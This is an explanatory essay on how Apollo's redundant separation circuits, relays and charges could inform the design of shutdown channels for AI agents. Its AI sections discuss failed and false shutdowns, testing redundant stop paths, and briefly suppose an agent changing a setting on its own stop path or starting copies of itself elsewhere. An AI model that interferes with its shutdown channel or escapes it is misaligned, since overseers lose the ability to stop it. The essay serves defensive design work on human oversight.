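# Apollo's redundant separation system as a model for shutdown channels in AI agents

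## What did Apollo have to separate, and what must an AI shutdown channel do?

Apollo's separation system was the set of control boxes, batteries and explosive charges that took the Apollo spacecraft apart piece by piece on its way to the Moon and back. NASA landed six crews on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and on every flight the astronauts' lives depended on parts of the spacecraft separating at the right moment. The designers therefore required that no single failed part could prevent a separation or trigger one early.

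An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools and accounts, so it can carry out tasks such as repairing software or paying invoices. The people who run one need a way to stop it. Like an Apollo separation, the stop must happen when someone calls for it, and only then, so the Apollo rule might help guide its design. NASA's engineers wrote that rule for relays and explosives, so applying it to software needs testing, and it may hold only in part.

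### The separations of a lunar mission

Three astronauts rode in the cone-shaped command module, the only part that returned to Earth. The service module behind it held the main engine, the oxygen and the fuel cells that made electricity. The lunar module, a two-stage lander, travelled inside an adapter between the service module and the third stage of the Saturn V rocket. Simmons (1969), in *Apollo Spacecraft Pyrotechnics*, counted 218 explosively loaded parts on each spacecraft. Some opened valves or deployed parachutes, and others cut the vehicle apart at six major joints.

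The spacecraft's first separation came about three minutes after launch, when the crew jettisoned the escape tower once the second stage was burning. The tower stood on top of the command module and carried a rocket that could pull the crew away from a failing booster. According to NASA's *Launch Escape Subsystem*, a protective cover fixed to the tower enclosed the whole command module and came away with the tower. If the tower had stayed on, the cover would have stayed over the parachutes and the crew could not have landed alive. Jettisoning it too early would have left them with no quick way off the first stage.

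About four hours into the mission, the crew left the third stage behind. Explosive cords cut the adapter into four panels, which swung outward and flew off, as Falbo and Robinson (1973) describe in *Apollo Experience Report*. If this separation had failed, the astronauts would have been stuck to a spent rocket stage, with their main engine enclosed in the adapter. They also needed the separation to escape in an abort after the launch escape tower was gone. If the charges had fired while the rocket was still thrusting, the structure supporting the spacecraft would have broken apart.

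The command and service modules then turned round and docked with the lander. A third set of charges broke the four straps that tied it down, and the modules pulled it free. A failure at this point would have prevented the landing, but the crew could still have gone home. In its *Flight Mission Rule Rationale Document* (1970) for Apollo 14, NASA judged it an unacceptable risk to respond by firing the lander's two stages apart while it was still in its housing, because nobody could predict what the lower stage would do. Releasing the straps early, during launch, would have let the lander loose inside its housing.

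The lander itself had to separate into two stages to leave the Moon. NASA's *LM & SLA Overview* describes the lower stage as the means of landing and then the launch platform, while the upper stage held the two astronauts and the engine that would return them. If the stages had failed to separate, both men would have been stranded. The crew could also separate the stages deliberately during the descent, in a timed sequence that readied the upper engine. An unplanned separation during the descent would have removed the landing engine before the upper engine was ready.

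Once the whole crew was back in the command module in lunar orbit, explosive charges cut the docking ring and released the lander. If the ring had failed to separate, the lander would have stayed attached to the command module's nose, where the parachutes were. Cutting the ring while two men were still on the surface would have left them nothing to dock with, so they could have reached the command module only by spacewalk. NASA was late to recognize the danger of firing these charges early. *Apollo Experience Report* (Johnson, 1975) dates the extra circuit breakers to December 1971, after four landings. Engineers added them because a reliability review had reclassified the switches for this cut as critical to crew safety if they operated prematurely.

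The last of the six cuts separated the command module from the service module shortly before reentry. A failed cut would have left the service module covering the heat shield, and a cut made days early would have deprived the crew of their engine and most of their oxygen and power. Apollo 13 came close to this second situation in April 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded. Johnson (2018) recalled in *Lessons Learned from 50+ Years in Human Spaceflight and Safety* that the command module had only its entry batteries left. The crew survived by using the lander.

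Apollo 8 had flown to the Moon in 1968 with no lander to retreat to. Shortly before that flight, switches similar to the ones that commanded this separation had failed. A loose contact button could bridge the gap inside the switch and trigger its function without a command. There was no time to replace the switches, so the commander opened circuit breakers during the launch, once the tower was gone, to cut their power.

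### The rule and its two halves

Johnson's 1975 report lists 21 design criteria for the sequencer, a set of boxes containing relays and timers that fired the explosives in the right order. The first is that no single-point failure, meaning one fault on its own, may cause "either premature operation or loss of a function".

The criterion gives equal weight to the loss of a function and to its premature operation. The usual picture of Apollo's redundancy, two of everything in case one breaks, covers only the loss. Simmons reports that NASA classed most of the explosive functions as "crew critical" because either failure could kill the astronauts.

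The need to fire reliably conflicts with the need to avoid firing by accident, because adding a second switch that can fire a charge adds another way for it to fire too early. According to the *Apollo Operations Handbook* (1969), the designers put two sets of contacts in each firing circuit and required both to close. This made early firing much less likely, but it also made the circuit less likely to fire at all, so they added a second, independent circuit with its own explosive component.

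NASA did not apply all 21 criteria everywhere. Two of the control boxes each housed both of the supposedly separate systems because space and time were short.

### The vocabulary of reliability

A redundant system has more than one way to perform a function, so it can still perform that function if one of them fails. The service module had three fuel cells, and Low writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that one alone could have brought the spacecraft back from the Moon.

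Redundant parts can be arranged in parallel or in series. In parallel, either part can do the job alone. The crew had two switches for jettisoning the escape tower, for example, and one was enough. In series, both parts must operate, as with a bank deposit box that needs the customer's key and the bank's. Apollo 14's controllers likewise had to send two commands to fire a small mortar that the astronauts set up on the lunar surface for an experiment.

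Parallel parts protect against a part that fails to operate, and series parts against one that operates when it shouldn't. The drogue parachutes, which slowed the command module before its main parachutes opened, combined the two without any electronics. Cords held each canopy partly closed for its first ten seconds so that the shock of filling would not damage it. Each drogue had two cords, and both had to be cut before the canopy could open fully, so a cutter that fired early would not release it. Each cord had two cutters, either of which could sever it, so the cord would still be cut if one of them never fired.

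Redundancy provides its full benefit only if the parts are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Johnson's 2018 paper describes a case from the summer of 1973 in which they were not. An Apollo spacecraft docked to the Skylab space station began to leak oxidizer, and engineers concluded that a loose connector was to blame. The connector had a metal seal with a rubber ring as backup. When the metal seal did not seat, oxidizer reached the rubber and degraded it, so the first failure caused the second. A loose joint of this kind could still pass the leak test before flight.

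A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several redundant channels together. Lightning struck Apollo 12 about 36 seconds after launch and disconnected all three fuel cells at once. Batteries in the command module kept some power on until the crew could reconnect the fuel cells. An extra fuel cell would not have helped, but the batteries did because they were a different kind of power source. Engineers use the term diversity for building redundant channels on different principles, parts or software so that they are less likely to share a fault. Johnson drew the same lesson from that flight and added that placing redundant systems in different parts of the vehicle can also help.

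Another approach is fail-safe design, in which losing power or signal leaves the system in its safer state, like a lift whose brakes clamp when the electricity goes off. Apollo could make only limited use of this for its separations, because the safer state changed during the flight. The crew still needed the escape tower two minutes after launch but had to be rid of it before landing.

### What an AI agent consists of

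A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. At the agent's centre is the model, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn input, mostly text, into output. The model can only produce text, such as a request to look up an invoice or send a payment. A separate program, the agent runtime, gives the model its instructions, reads its output, carries out the request and returns the result to the model for the next round.

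The agent's tools are the operations that the runtime can carry out on request, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or calling the bank's payment service. Many tools need credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a request comes from an authorised account. The runtime needs a host machine, either a physical computer or a simulated one in a data centre. The model often runs elsewhere, on computers belonging to the firm that supplies it.

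People can intervene in this loop to different degrees. A pause stops the loop between rounds and keeps the record of the work so the agent can resume. An override is any command that takes precedence over what the agent is doing, even one as narrow as cancelling a single payment while the rest go ahead. Shutdown is the broadest override, after which the agent takes no further steps and has no means of taking any.

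Apollo's controllers used separate words for comparable commands. NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) defines a hold as interrupting the countdown, a cutoff as stopping the launch sequence after its automatic part has begun, and an abort as ending the mission by separating the spacecraft from the rocket before it reaches orbit. These correspond only loosely to commands for an AI agent, but the reason for separate words also applies to agents, because pausing one does not take away its credentials or stop a payment that has already reached the bank.

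A shutdown channel is the complete path from the decision to stop an agent to the action that stops it. It includes the signal, the power or permissions the signal needs, and the component that carries it out. On Apollo, the path ran from a switch or timer, through relays and a battery, to the charge that cut the metal. For the payment agent, it might run from a manager's decision, through a login and a button on a web page, to the runtime. A second button that sends the same message to the same runtime is not a second channel, because neither button works if the runtime has frozen.

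An AI shutdown channel can go wrong in both of the ways that worried Apollo's designers. In a failed shutdown, the agent doesn't stop when someone needs it to, and keeps paying a fraudulent invoice, for example. In a false shutdown, the agent stops unnecessarily, perhaps halfway through paying the month's wages. Faulty equipment or a mistaken decision can cause a false shutdown. To guard against mistaken decisions on Apollo 11, NASA had ground controllers base a manual abort request, where possible, on two independent indications of the failure.

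### What would count as transfer

Applied to an AI agent, the Apollo rule is that no single fault may cause a failed shutdown or a false one. The rule transfers only if it has a definite meaning for an agent, engineers can meet it with methods they already know, and someone can check that they have.

Separation was easy to define on Apollo because a metal tie had either parted or not. An agent's operators must first decide whether "stopped" covers only the runtime or also jobs the agent has started on other machines and any other copies of it. They must also decide what counts as a single fault. A frozen program or an expired password is clearly comparable to a broken relay. It is less clear whether to count the agent's own actions, such as changing a setting on its stop path. Apollo offers no precedent for this because its explosive bolts could not alter their own firing circuits.

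Apollo's engineers met their rule with duplicate, isolated circuits made of parts they could buy and test. An agent's second shutdown channel would likewise need to use ordinary computing methods. If it depended on a technique that nobody has invented yet, someone deploying an agent this year could not follow the rule.

Checking is the easiest condition to skip, because a system with a failed backup looks like a healthy one until the primary fails. Johnson's criteria called for test points on every redundant element and circuit, and the recommendations for later spacecraft include tests to confirm that redundant systems work independently of each other. The same standard for an agent would mean disabling one shutdown channel and showing that the other still stops the agent. It would also mean introducing faults one at a time into a working agent and showing that none of them stops it.

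The answer may differ between agents. An agent that runs on one machine with one bank login might pass on all three counts, while one that can start copies of itself elsewhere might fail on the first.

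## How did Apollo's duplicate circuits and charges work?

Three metal straps called tension ties held Apollo's command module to its service module, and a bundle of wires called the umbilical ran between them. To separate the modules before reentry, one movement of a switch had to break all of these connections in the right order. The other separations used the same kind of circuit.

### From the switch to the cut strap

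Two sets of equipment, system A and system B, worked in parallel. Each had logic circuits, whose relays and timers determined what happened and when, and firing circuits, which carried current to the explosives. According to the *Apollo Operations Handbook*, the logic circuits ran on the large batteries that powered the command module during reentry, while the firing circuits had two small batteries of their own, one for A and one for B. The crew could check the small batteries on a voltmeter and, if one was weak, use circuit breakers to connect a large battery in its place.

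The crew armed the logic and the firing power with separate switches. A mechanical lock held the firing switch in its safe position until an astronaut removed the lock with a key. To separate the modules, the crew then closed either of two separation switches. Each had two sets of contacts on one lever, one for system A and one for system B, so either switch started both.

The first relays to close cut off the electricity in the wires between the modules by firing gas cartridges in four circuit interrupters. Two interrupters pulled apart the plugs joining the modules, and the other two disconnected battery power from the service module. The same command pressurised the fuel tanks for the command module's small steering thrusters and connected the module's batteries to its main power lines so that it could fly alone.

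The command also started two controllers in the service module. These ran on that module's fuel cells and fired its thrusters to back it away. Their start signal passed through the switch that set which module's thrusters the crew controlled. If the crew had tested the command module's thrusters, they had to switch control back to the service module before separating, or the service module would not back away.

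A tenth of a second after the command, explosives drove the guillotine's two blades through the wires. The delay ensured that the wires were dead before the blades cut them. At the same moment as the guillotine fired, other charges cut the three ties. After another 1.7 seconds, a further set of relays removed the firing power so that any wires the blades had pressed together could not drain the batteries.

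Each firing circuit contained two relays in series. A relay is a switch in which current through an electromagnet's coil moves metal contacts to open or close a second circuit. Until the relays closed, their resting contacts connected the initiator to ground to protect against stray current.

Inside the initiator, the current heated a fine wire that touched an explosive mixture. At ordinary temperatures, 3.5 amperes set off the mixture within ten milliseconds, but the initiator had to withstand one ampere for five minutes without firing. Hot gas from the mixture then set off lead azide, a sensitive explosive in the detonator, which set off a more powerful one called RDX.

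The detonator fired a linear-shaped charge, a strip of explosive with a V-shaped cross-section that concentrates the blast into a narrow cutting jet. Falbo and Robinson give its load as 100 grains of RDX per foot, or about 21 grams per metre. Each tie had two of these charges, each with its own detonator, and either charge alone could cut the tie.

This layout could survive several kinds of fault. If system A's battery had died, system B would still have cut all three ties. The separation would also have worked with a dud charge from A on one tie and a dud from B on another, because each tie would still have had a working charge. If one firing relay had closed without a command on the way to the Moon, the other would have kept the circuit open.

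The series relays gave no protection against a false signal from the separation switch, because it would activate both relays. For this reason, a loose contact inside the switch worried NASA before Apollo 8. In August 1969 NASA changed the switches' power source on later spacecraft. Johnson explains that this let the crew keep the switches disarmed except during launch and reentry. A faulty switch could still have sent a false signal during those phases, but not in the days between them.

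### Keeping the two systems apart

Gary Johnson was responsible for designing and testing this sequencing system, according to a biographical note in a later NASA paper. His criteria call for two systems that are electrically isolated, separately powered and separately initiated. Several other criteria give practical ways to achieve this.

One design rule forbids electrical crossovers between systems A and B except through relay contacts. A relay's coil and contacts are not electrically connected, so system A can close a contact in system B without sending current into B's wiring. This keeps a short circuit or surge in A from reaching B.

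Apollo used such crossovers for several vital functions. Simmons writes that the parachute system's designers interconnected the relay coils so that either logic circuit could operate the contacts for both firing circuits. If logic A failed, logic B could still fire both sets of explosives. But a relay contact passes on a mistaken command even though it blocks a surge, so an error in one logic circuit could also fire both sets.

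Falbo and Robinson recommended both parallel and series redundancy for later spacecraft, and warned against defeating it with interconnections and crossovers like these. Designers of an AI agent with two shutdown channels would face the same choice about whether to let each channel pass its stop command to the other. Linking them would make a failed shutdown less likely but a false one more likely.

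Redundant functions also had to be in separate controllers, and redundant firing circuits had to pass through separate connectors so that one loose plug could not disable both. Logic and firing wires could not share a connector. Johnson's list also required plugs shaped so that nobody could attach an ordinary cable to an explosive device or swap two neighbouring explosive connectors.

The two systems were designed so that a fault in one would not spread to the other. Each firing circuit contained a fusistor, a resistor that also acts as a fuse, and at 20 amperes it broke the circuit in less than a fifth of a second. Without it, a short circuit in one firing line could have drained the battery that every other charge in that system needed. The logic and firing circuits also had separate connections to ground.

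Isolating the two systems from each other does not help when something outside reaches both at once. Radio transmissions were one such threat, because the wires leading to an initiator could act as an antenna and pick up a dangerous amount of energy. The designers twisted each pair of wires together, 20 turns to the foot, and enclosed it in a grounded metal shield. Each system had to withstand the radio energy by itself, since the other would be exposed to the same transmission.

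Vibration was another threat to both relays in a series pair. A relay's contacts move in one plane, and a strong enough shake in that plane could close them without any current in the coil. If both relays were mounted the same way, one shake might close them together, and the second would give no protection. The designers mounted the two relays at right angles, so that a shake in the direction that could close one would act across the other's line of movement. This made vibration less likely to close both, without requiring additional or different parts.

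Another criterion required timers to "fail long", meaning that a broken timer should never reach the end of its countdown. If one system's timer stopped, the other system could still do the job, but it could not undo an event that a faulty timer had triggered early. Where designers could influence how a part failed, it was therefore better for the part to fail in a way that duplication could cover. In ground tests in 1967 and 1968, however, two of the service module's timers ran out with no delay.

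Every function that the crew's safety depended on had to have a manual backup. For example, pressure-sensitive switches normally started the parachute sequence at about 24,000 feet, but the astronauts also had switches to jettison the parachute cover and deploy each set of parachutes. After a manual switch failed in a test in December 1965, NASA approved a second panel switch for the safety functions that the crew started by hand.

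Some backups used a different device. If the small motor meant to carry the escape tower away failed to ignite, the crew could fire the tower's main escape motor instead. This worked only if the nuts holding the tower had already broken, and only the two jettison switches could break them.

### How far the duplication went

Simmons counted 143 cartridges on each spacecraft, which made up most of its explosive parts. A cartridge is a casing that holds one or sometimes two initiators, and usually a further charge. It might produce gas to push a piston, a flame to light a rocket motor or a detonation to cut metal. Duplicating every mechanism would have taken more room and weight than the spacecraft could spare, so NASA duplicated the whole system where it could, and smaller and smaller parts where it could not.

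| What NASA duplicated | Example | What A and B still shared |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | Thrusters that pushed off the cover over the parachutes | The cover itself |
| The cartridge | Two gas cartridges for the piston that opened the escape tower's steering fins | The piston and fins |
| The initiator | Two initiators in the cartridge that drove a blade through a parachute line | The cartridge's main charge and the blade |
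| The wire inside the initiator | The original Apollo initiator, which had two heating wires | The initiator's casing and explosive |

With each step down the order, the two systems share more parts. If they share a blade and it jams, it will fail to cut the parachute line whichever initiator fired it. The ties between the command and service modules ranked near the top because each had two complete charges, and the only shared part was the strap that had to break.

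Space was tight around the parachute lines. A fitting called the flowerpot held five blades, one to cut each line from the two drogue and three main parachutes. There was room for only one cartridge per blade, so each cartridge had two initiators, one wired to A and one to B. The ten initiators sat so close together that the metal washers normally used to seal them would have overlapped, so the engineers glued the initiators in place instead.

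Crowding also created a new way for a charge to fire early. The drogue and main parachute blades had to cut at different times, and a wrongly connected wire could have cut a main parachute loose before it opened. The engineers gave the cartridges different screw threads and used four patterns of slots in the plugs so each wire would fit only where it belonged. Using two initiators per blade made a failure to cut less likely but doubled the number of connections that someone could get wrong.

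At the last level in the table, the first Apollo initiator had two wires, one for each system, in contact with the same explosive mixture. Putting A and B together in such a small part created an electrical path between them. Falbo and Robinson report that a difference of about 50 volts between the wires could damage the explosive, and that static electricity occasionally fired a unit by accident.

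NASA replaced the two-wire initiator with a single-wire one. Simmons explains that the engineers could better provide the necessary redundancy at higher levels of assembly. Removing the second wire made accidental firing less likely, and systems A and B could still each have their own initiator.

Two control boxes each housed both systems. One contained test connections and some of the parachute relays. The other was the controller that switched between the two modules' thrusters, so even the separation of the command and service modules depended on equipment that broke the rule about separate controllers. The circuits inside each box could still be duplicates, but a fire or a blow to the box could have damaged both.

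### Why NASA chose relays

Engineers in Houston first planned a duplicate relay system for the early test flights, using parts like those from Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. In March 1962 NASA gave the work to the contractor building the command and service modules. The contractor chose solid-state logic, which uses transistors instead of moving contacts, with motor-driven switches to deliver the power.

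Many failures followed in preflight tests of an uncrewed craft called boilerplate 13, and NASA reviewed the design in March 1964. Johnson reports that the reviewers found it unnecessarily complex, with many single faults that could make events happen out of order. A subcontractor compared the two approaches in April and concluded that relays would be simpler, more flexible and more reliable. By June NASA had reviewed a relay version of the main controllers and judged it satisfactory. The motor-driven switches were removed from the sequencers later that summer, after tests showed they were slow and sensitive to temperature.

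Simplicity made it easier to meet the rule that no single fault could cause or prevent a separation. To show that a design met the rule, engineers had to work out what would happen when each part failed, and fewer parts meant fewer cases. A relay's contacts also leave a visible gap when they are open. A transistor can fail by conducting permanently, as happened in both of the timers that ran out at once. The relay design still used transistors in its timers and in the circuits that activated the parachute controllers, so NASA had reduced this danger but not removed it.

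Relay contacts could chatter, particularly under vibration, and flux from soldering could leave a film on them that blocked the current. NASA dealt with both problems by changing the relays, embedding them in a solid compound and cycling each one repeatedly before accepting it.

A January 1965 proposal would have simplified the system further by combining the five controllers in each system into two, saving weight and space. It also called for a study of solid-state circuits for later spacecraft. NASA rejected the proposal in June because it expected its experience with the existing equipment to provide more reliability than a simpler new design would. A year earlier, NASA had replaced a complicated design that kept failing, but by 1965 the existing equipment had a test history that a replacement would have lacked.

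### One initiator for every charge

NASA followed the same reasoning with the initiator. It used one standard design in every electrically fired device on the spacecraft instead of letting each supplier develop its own. The ties, the escape tower and the parachutes all used this design, in both A and B.

The main benefit of using the same initiator in different devices was test data. The reliability target for the explosive devices was 0.9999, or no more than one failure in 10,000 firings on average. Falbo and Robinson calculated that demonstrating this directly with 95 per cent confidence would have taken about 45,000 firings with at most one failure. NASA considered that impractical and relied partly on statistical estimates from smaller tests. By the time of Apollo 13, its suppliers and engineers had used or tested more than 20,000 of the older two-wire initiators and about 7,000 of the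 newer ones. With a different initiator for each device, the same effort would have produced far less evidence about any one of them.

Each spacecraft carried about 140 initiators, so every flight added to their record. Simmons wrote in 1969 that neither version was known to have failed when it received the recommended current. Standardisation also saved time and money, although the contractors tended to drift towards their own designs.

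Systems A and B had separate initiators of the same design. A random defect in one would not affect the other, but a design mistake or a contaminated batch could have disabled both. Using a different initiator for B would have protected against this, but NASA would then have had two designs to understand and less test data for each.

The choice seems reasonable because the initiator had 12 basic parts and one job, and engineers could fire thousands of samples under extreme conditions to look for weaknesses. A component shared by two shutdown channels for an AI agent would need comparable evidence of reliability, which would be hard to gather for a login service that changes every week.

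NASA also guarded against bad batches, or lots, of explosive parts. Inspectors examined every part without firing it, then fired random samples from each lot. Before each flight, engineers at the Kennedy Space Center fired one more unit from every lot of each device installed on the spacecraft. A computer database recorded serial and lot numbers, and NASA was expanding it so that staff could find every unit from a suspect lot. In July 1969, two of four detonators, another shared part, failed to detonate fully in a lot test because alcohol had contaminated them.

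A second manufacturer qualified to make the initiator, but NASA tested the two firms' products to ensure they were interchangeable, so the second supplier did not add a different design.

Using the same initiator everywhere also made it easier to install one in the wrong place. After manufacture, technicians could block slots in its plug in any of nine patterns, so that it accepted only the matching cable. NASA reserved one pattern for experimental and rejected units and banned it from the spacecraft, so none of the firing cables would fit a reject installed by mistake.

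## Did Apollo's redundancy hold up in tests and in flight?

The equipment had an almost perfect record by NASA's own count. Falbo and Robinson wrote in 1973 that nobody had detected a failed explosive device on any Apollo mission, and Johnson reported in 1975 that the sequencers had never failed in flight, with or without a crew. However, on the first flight of a complete set of sequencers, one of the two systems lost power on the way down. Ground tests and design reviews also found faults that could have disabled both systems or left the backup useless, some of them only after astronauts had landed on the Moon.

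### How much the flights could show

Two flights gave strong evidence because the equipment worked even though something else went badly wrong. In May 1965 NASA launched an uncrewed mock-up of the spacecraft to test the escape system. A fin on the booster jammed, and the booster spun faster and faster until it broke apart after about 25 seconds. The breakup snapped wires that carried current from the spacecraft through the booster. Johnson explains that engineers doubted a transmitted abort signal would be reliable, so they had made the loss of current the signal instead. The escape rocket automatically pulled the spacecraft clear.

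The lightning that struck Apollo 12 in 1969 tested the protection against early firing. None of the explosives went off, and Johnson credits the sequencers' shielding against electrical interference.

The routine successes are weaker evidence. Johnson's 1975 report covers 15 flights of the command and service modules, 11 of them with crews. A separation with a one in ten chance of failing each time would still work on all 15 flights about one time in five. If each attempt has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 15 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^15, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 0.18. The flights alone therefore cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of almost one in five, whereas NASA's target for the explosive devices was one in 10,000.

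Engineers fired about 250 of each type of cartridge on the ground during qualification. Even if every one worked, that would only lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.2 per cent. Falbo and Robinson had no doubt that the devices were reliable, but they conceded that engineers had developed many of the designs by intuition and trial and error. Someone who has stopped an AI agent 15 times without trouble likewise has weak evidence about how often the stop will fail.

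A successful separation could also hide a failed backup. If one of the two charges on a tie had failed to fire, the other would have cut it, and the evidence would have burned up with the service module. Engineers knew that the data radioed from Apollo 4 in 1967 could not reveal every loss of redundancy, so they tested the sequence controllers after the flight. They found no failures, but they could not test charges that had already exploded.

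### The wire left in AS-201

One flight lost a system, the uncrewed AS-201 test on 26 February 1966. It lasted 37 minutes and came down 72 kilometres from its target, according to NASA's *Apollo*.

Designers had planned a temperature control system for the service module, then dropped it and removed it from the drawings. One of its wires stayed in the spacecraft, running through the umbilical between the modules and connected to the circuit breaker that powered system B's relays. Engineers had arranged to turn off power to the wires on the drawings before the guillotine cut them, but this wire wasn't on the drawings, so it was still live when it was cut. It shorted in the heat of reentry, the breaker opened, and system B lost power.

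System A carried out the landing sequence, and ships recovered the capsule. Two functions failed because each needed both systems: releasing the main parachutes after splashdown and dumping propellant from one of the two sets of thrusters. Johnson thought a late parachute release might have caused Apollo 7 to turn over in the water. But releasing the parachutes in the air would have been far worse, so there is a case for requiring both systems to trigger the release, even though that leaves it without a backup.

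The short disabled system B and, according to Johnson's 2018 paper, switched the steering commands from the capsule's thrusters to those of the service module, which had already separated. The capsule could no longer steer and fell in a steady roll. Voltage also dropped on both main power lines until the breakers opened. A wire that no longer had any function had disrupted equipment that a crew would have needed to survive. Johnson concluded that designers should never let a nonessential circuit affect an essential one.

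NASA could still report no sequencer failures because none of the sequencer's own parts had broken. The breaker opened under an overload, as it should have, and left system B's relays and timers without power. Counting failures by component helps engineers decide which box to redesign, but that count does not include the loss of a working system. The landing sequence was down to one of its two systems, and a fault in that one could have destroyed the capsule. The operators of an AI agent would need to count such losses, recording each time a shutdown channel was unavailable even if its own software had no bug.

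### Faults that could reach both systems

The most serious shared fault was in the glue that held the adapter's explosive cords. The cords were installed in pairs, each with an explosive core in a lead sheath. Engineers in Houston took some charges apart and found that the sheath had badly corroded wherever the glue touched it. As the glue cured, it produced acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, which corroded the lead.

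The explosive needed an undamaged sheath to confine it. Falbo and Robinson report that samples between three and a half and five years old detonated at speeds as low as 5,300 metres per second, compared with an average of 6,500. A second cord offered little protection because it had the same sheath and sat in the same glue for the same length of time. If what they call "almost routine" tests had not found the fault, it might have prevented a separation in flight. NASA recalled all the adapter charges and replaced the cords, using a glue it had tested with lead.

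The charges that cut the ties between the command and service modules also shared a weakness. After 72 hours at 120°F (49°C), they blistered and bulged, which changed the V-shaped angle that focused the blast. Engineers looked for impurities and contamination but never found the cause. Even the worst samples could still sever the ties, and in tests they broke plates 20 per cent beyond the requirement. NASA changed the end caps anyway and accepted only charges that kept their angle to within two degrees through repeated heating. Because a second charge on the same tie might have bulged as well, the extra cutting power protected against this defect in a way that duplication could not.

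Wiring could also undo the separation between redundant signals. Three circuits, spaced evenly around the launch vehicle's circumference, ran through it to detect a breakup, and the spacecraft aborted automatically if two of them went dead. If two passed through the same connector, a loose plug could cut both and trigger a false abort.

In May 1965, engineers found a connector with this kind of fault on the spacecraft that later flew as AS-201, and bypassed it with an extra wire. In November 1966, NASA began requiring separate connectors for redundant emergency signals. In May 1969, two months before the first Moon landing, engineers looking for an unrelated fault found two abort signals sharing one connector and two commands to shut down the booster's engines sharing another. For Apollo 11 and 12, technicians wired the plugs in place so they could not come loose. Later Apollo spacecraft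 were to have separate connectors.

The fault reappeared in September 1971, during the first checkout of a spacecraft built to carry crews to Skylab. Some emergency signals did not arrive, and engineers found that nobody had made the approved wiring change on any of the four Skylab vehicles. Johnson writes that the correction had been lost at each major change of spacecraft model. A team that moves an AI agent to a new runtime could lose a repair to its shutdown channel in the same way.

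### Backups that could not do the job alone

On 8 December 1971, engineers tested whether one explosive cord could cut the docking ring that joined the command module to the lander. The ring had two cords so that either could cut it if the other failed, but in this test the single cord did not cut all the way through.

The cords lay in a groove filled with adhesive. If technicians left gaps in the adhesive, the blast could expand into the empty space instead of cutting the metal. Falbo and Robinson report that the gaps could take up about as much room as the cord. NASA developed a procedure for applying the adhesive in three stages, with special tools to hold the cord in place. Several full tests then showed that one cord was enough.

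By the time of the failed test, four crews had landed on the Moon and returned safely. Their docking rings had separated, but that did not show whether one cord alone could have cut them. Better assembly was enough to fix the fault without a redesign, but engineers could find it only by testing one cord without the other.

Another backup, system B's main controller, failed to separate the command and service modules at low pressure during 1966 tests with crews in a vacuum chamber. It worked normally at sea-level pressure. When the manufacturer tested it in a chamber, the circuit opened above a simulated altitude of 23,000 feet and closed again below 19,000. Air bubbles in the flexible material around a diode had expanded and pulled the diode away from a poor solder joint.

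This controller could have passed a check on the launch pad and then stopped working before the crew needed it. NASA switched to a stiffer material and improved its control of soldering. Johnson recommended testing electrical equipment under flight conditions.

### Redundant parts that interfered with each other

The lander's legs stayed folded until it reached the Moon. An explosive released each leg by driving a blade through a strap, and a second explosive drove a backup blade from the opposite side. At first, both blades fired together. In qualification tests, they sometimes met in the middle and deflected each other, trapping the strap between them. A leg could then have stayed folded even though both explosives had worked.

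Earlier tests had shown that one blade could cut the strap by itself, so NASA fired the two blades one after the other, which made the second a true backup. If the first had already cut the strap, the crew fired the second only so that no live explosive remained.

Static electricity could also discharge between the two heating wires in the original initiator. A built-in gap let static jump safely to ground but did not prevent a discharge from one wire to the other. Simmons reports that the single-wire replacement could withstand 25,000 volts of static, up from 9,000.

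Firing redundant parts one after the other can cause its own problem. NASA's *The Initial Flight Anomalies of Skylab 1* describes a failed explosive separation on the Saturn V that carried the Skylab space station in May 1973. A large ring below the rocket's second stage should have dropped away about three minutes after launch. An explosive strip with a detonator at each end ran around the ring. On earlier flights, one command had fired both detonators at once, and the explosion travelled around the ring from both ends.

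For Skylab, engineers wanted redundant commands, so they connected each detonator to its own command channel, with the channels firing a tenth of a second apart. About a minute into the flight, a protective shield tore off the station, and falling debris probably damaged the strip. The first command cut only part of the ring. The ring then swung far enough to pull apart an electrical connector, so the second command could not reach its detonator. The investigators concluded that the earlier arrangement would probably have worked, depending on how badly the debris had damaged the strip. The rocket had enough spare performance to reach orbit with the ring still attached.

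This ring belonged to the launch vehicle, so its failure does not contradict the spacecraft's record, but it shows that designers need to consider what happens if the first channel only partly works. A delay kept the blades from colliding on the landing gear, but on Skylab it gave the first explosion time to disconnect the second. An AI agent could have a similar problem if its first shutdown channel cut the agent's network connection but left the program running, and the second channel needed that connection to deliver its command.

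### Paths nobody had designed

A sneak circuit is an unintended route that current can take through a system. In December 1971, the same month as the docking-ring test, a group searching for sneak circuits found one in the parachute controls. If the controller's only connection to ground broke, current could return through other wiring and deploy parachutes while their cover was still on, which could have killed the crew.

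The sneak circuit existed because of an earlier safety improvement. The original controller could fire explosives through single relays, so one faulty relay might have set them off early. In July 1965 NASA decided to add relays in series. Engineers put the new relays in a separate box wired to the controller from outside. In Johnson's view, redesigning the controller to include them would have been better. The modified box first flew in August 1966, so the sneak circuit had probably been present for more than five years.

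NASA added a second ground wire starting with Apollo 16. Johnson recommended sneak-circuit analysis for all critical wiring, because a change outside a box can create electrical paths that the box's designer never considered. His first criterion, that no single fault may cause early operation, applied to the whole system, so checking the old controller and the new relay box separately would not have been enough to show that the combination met it.

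A prelaunch test of Apollo 13 produced an unintended loop even though no parts were broken. Engineers were checking the automatic abort system with one set of switches in a different position than in earlier tests. A simulated abort command now activated a relay, which signaled to the ground equipment that the spacecraft was no longer in a safe state. The ground equipment cut the test power, the abort command stopped, and the relay returned to its safe position. This restored the test power, and the cycle began again.

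The relays cycled about 1,200 times, at roughly 70 milliseconds per cycle, before the operator switched off the power. They were built to withstand far more cycles, so NASA did not replace them. NASA returned the switches to their earlier position and changed the ground equipment so that the power would stay off once cut. Each piece of equipment had responded to its input as designed, but nobody had foreseen how the pieces would interact.

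### When more redundancy helps

The lightning strike on Apollo 12 also shows why Johnson's 2018 paper recommends making redundant systems different from each other or placing them apart. The strike stopped the command module's computer, which was the backup for guiding the launch, but the main guidance computer was in the rocket and kept working. If the two computers had been side by side, the strike might have stopped both.

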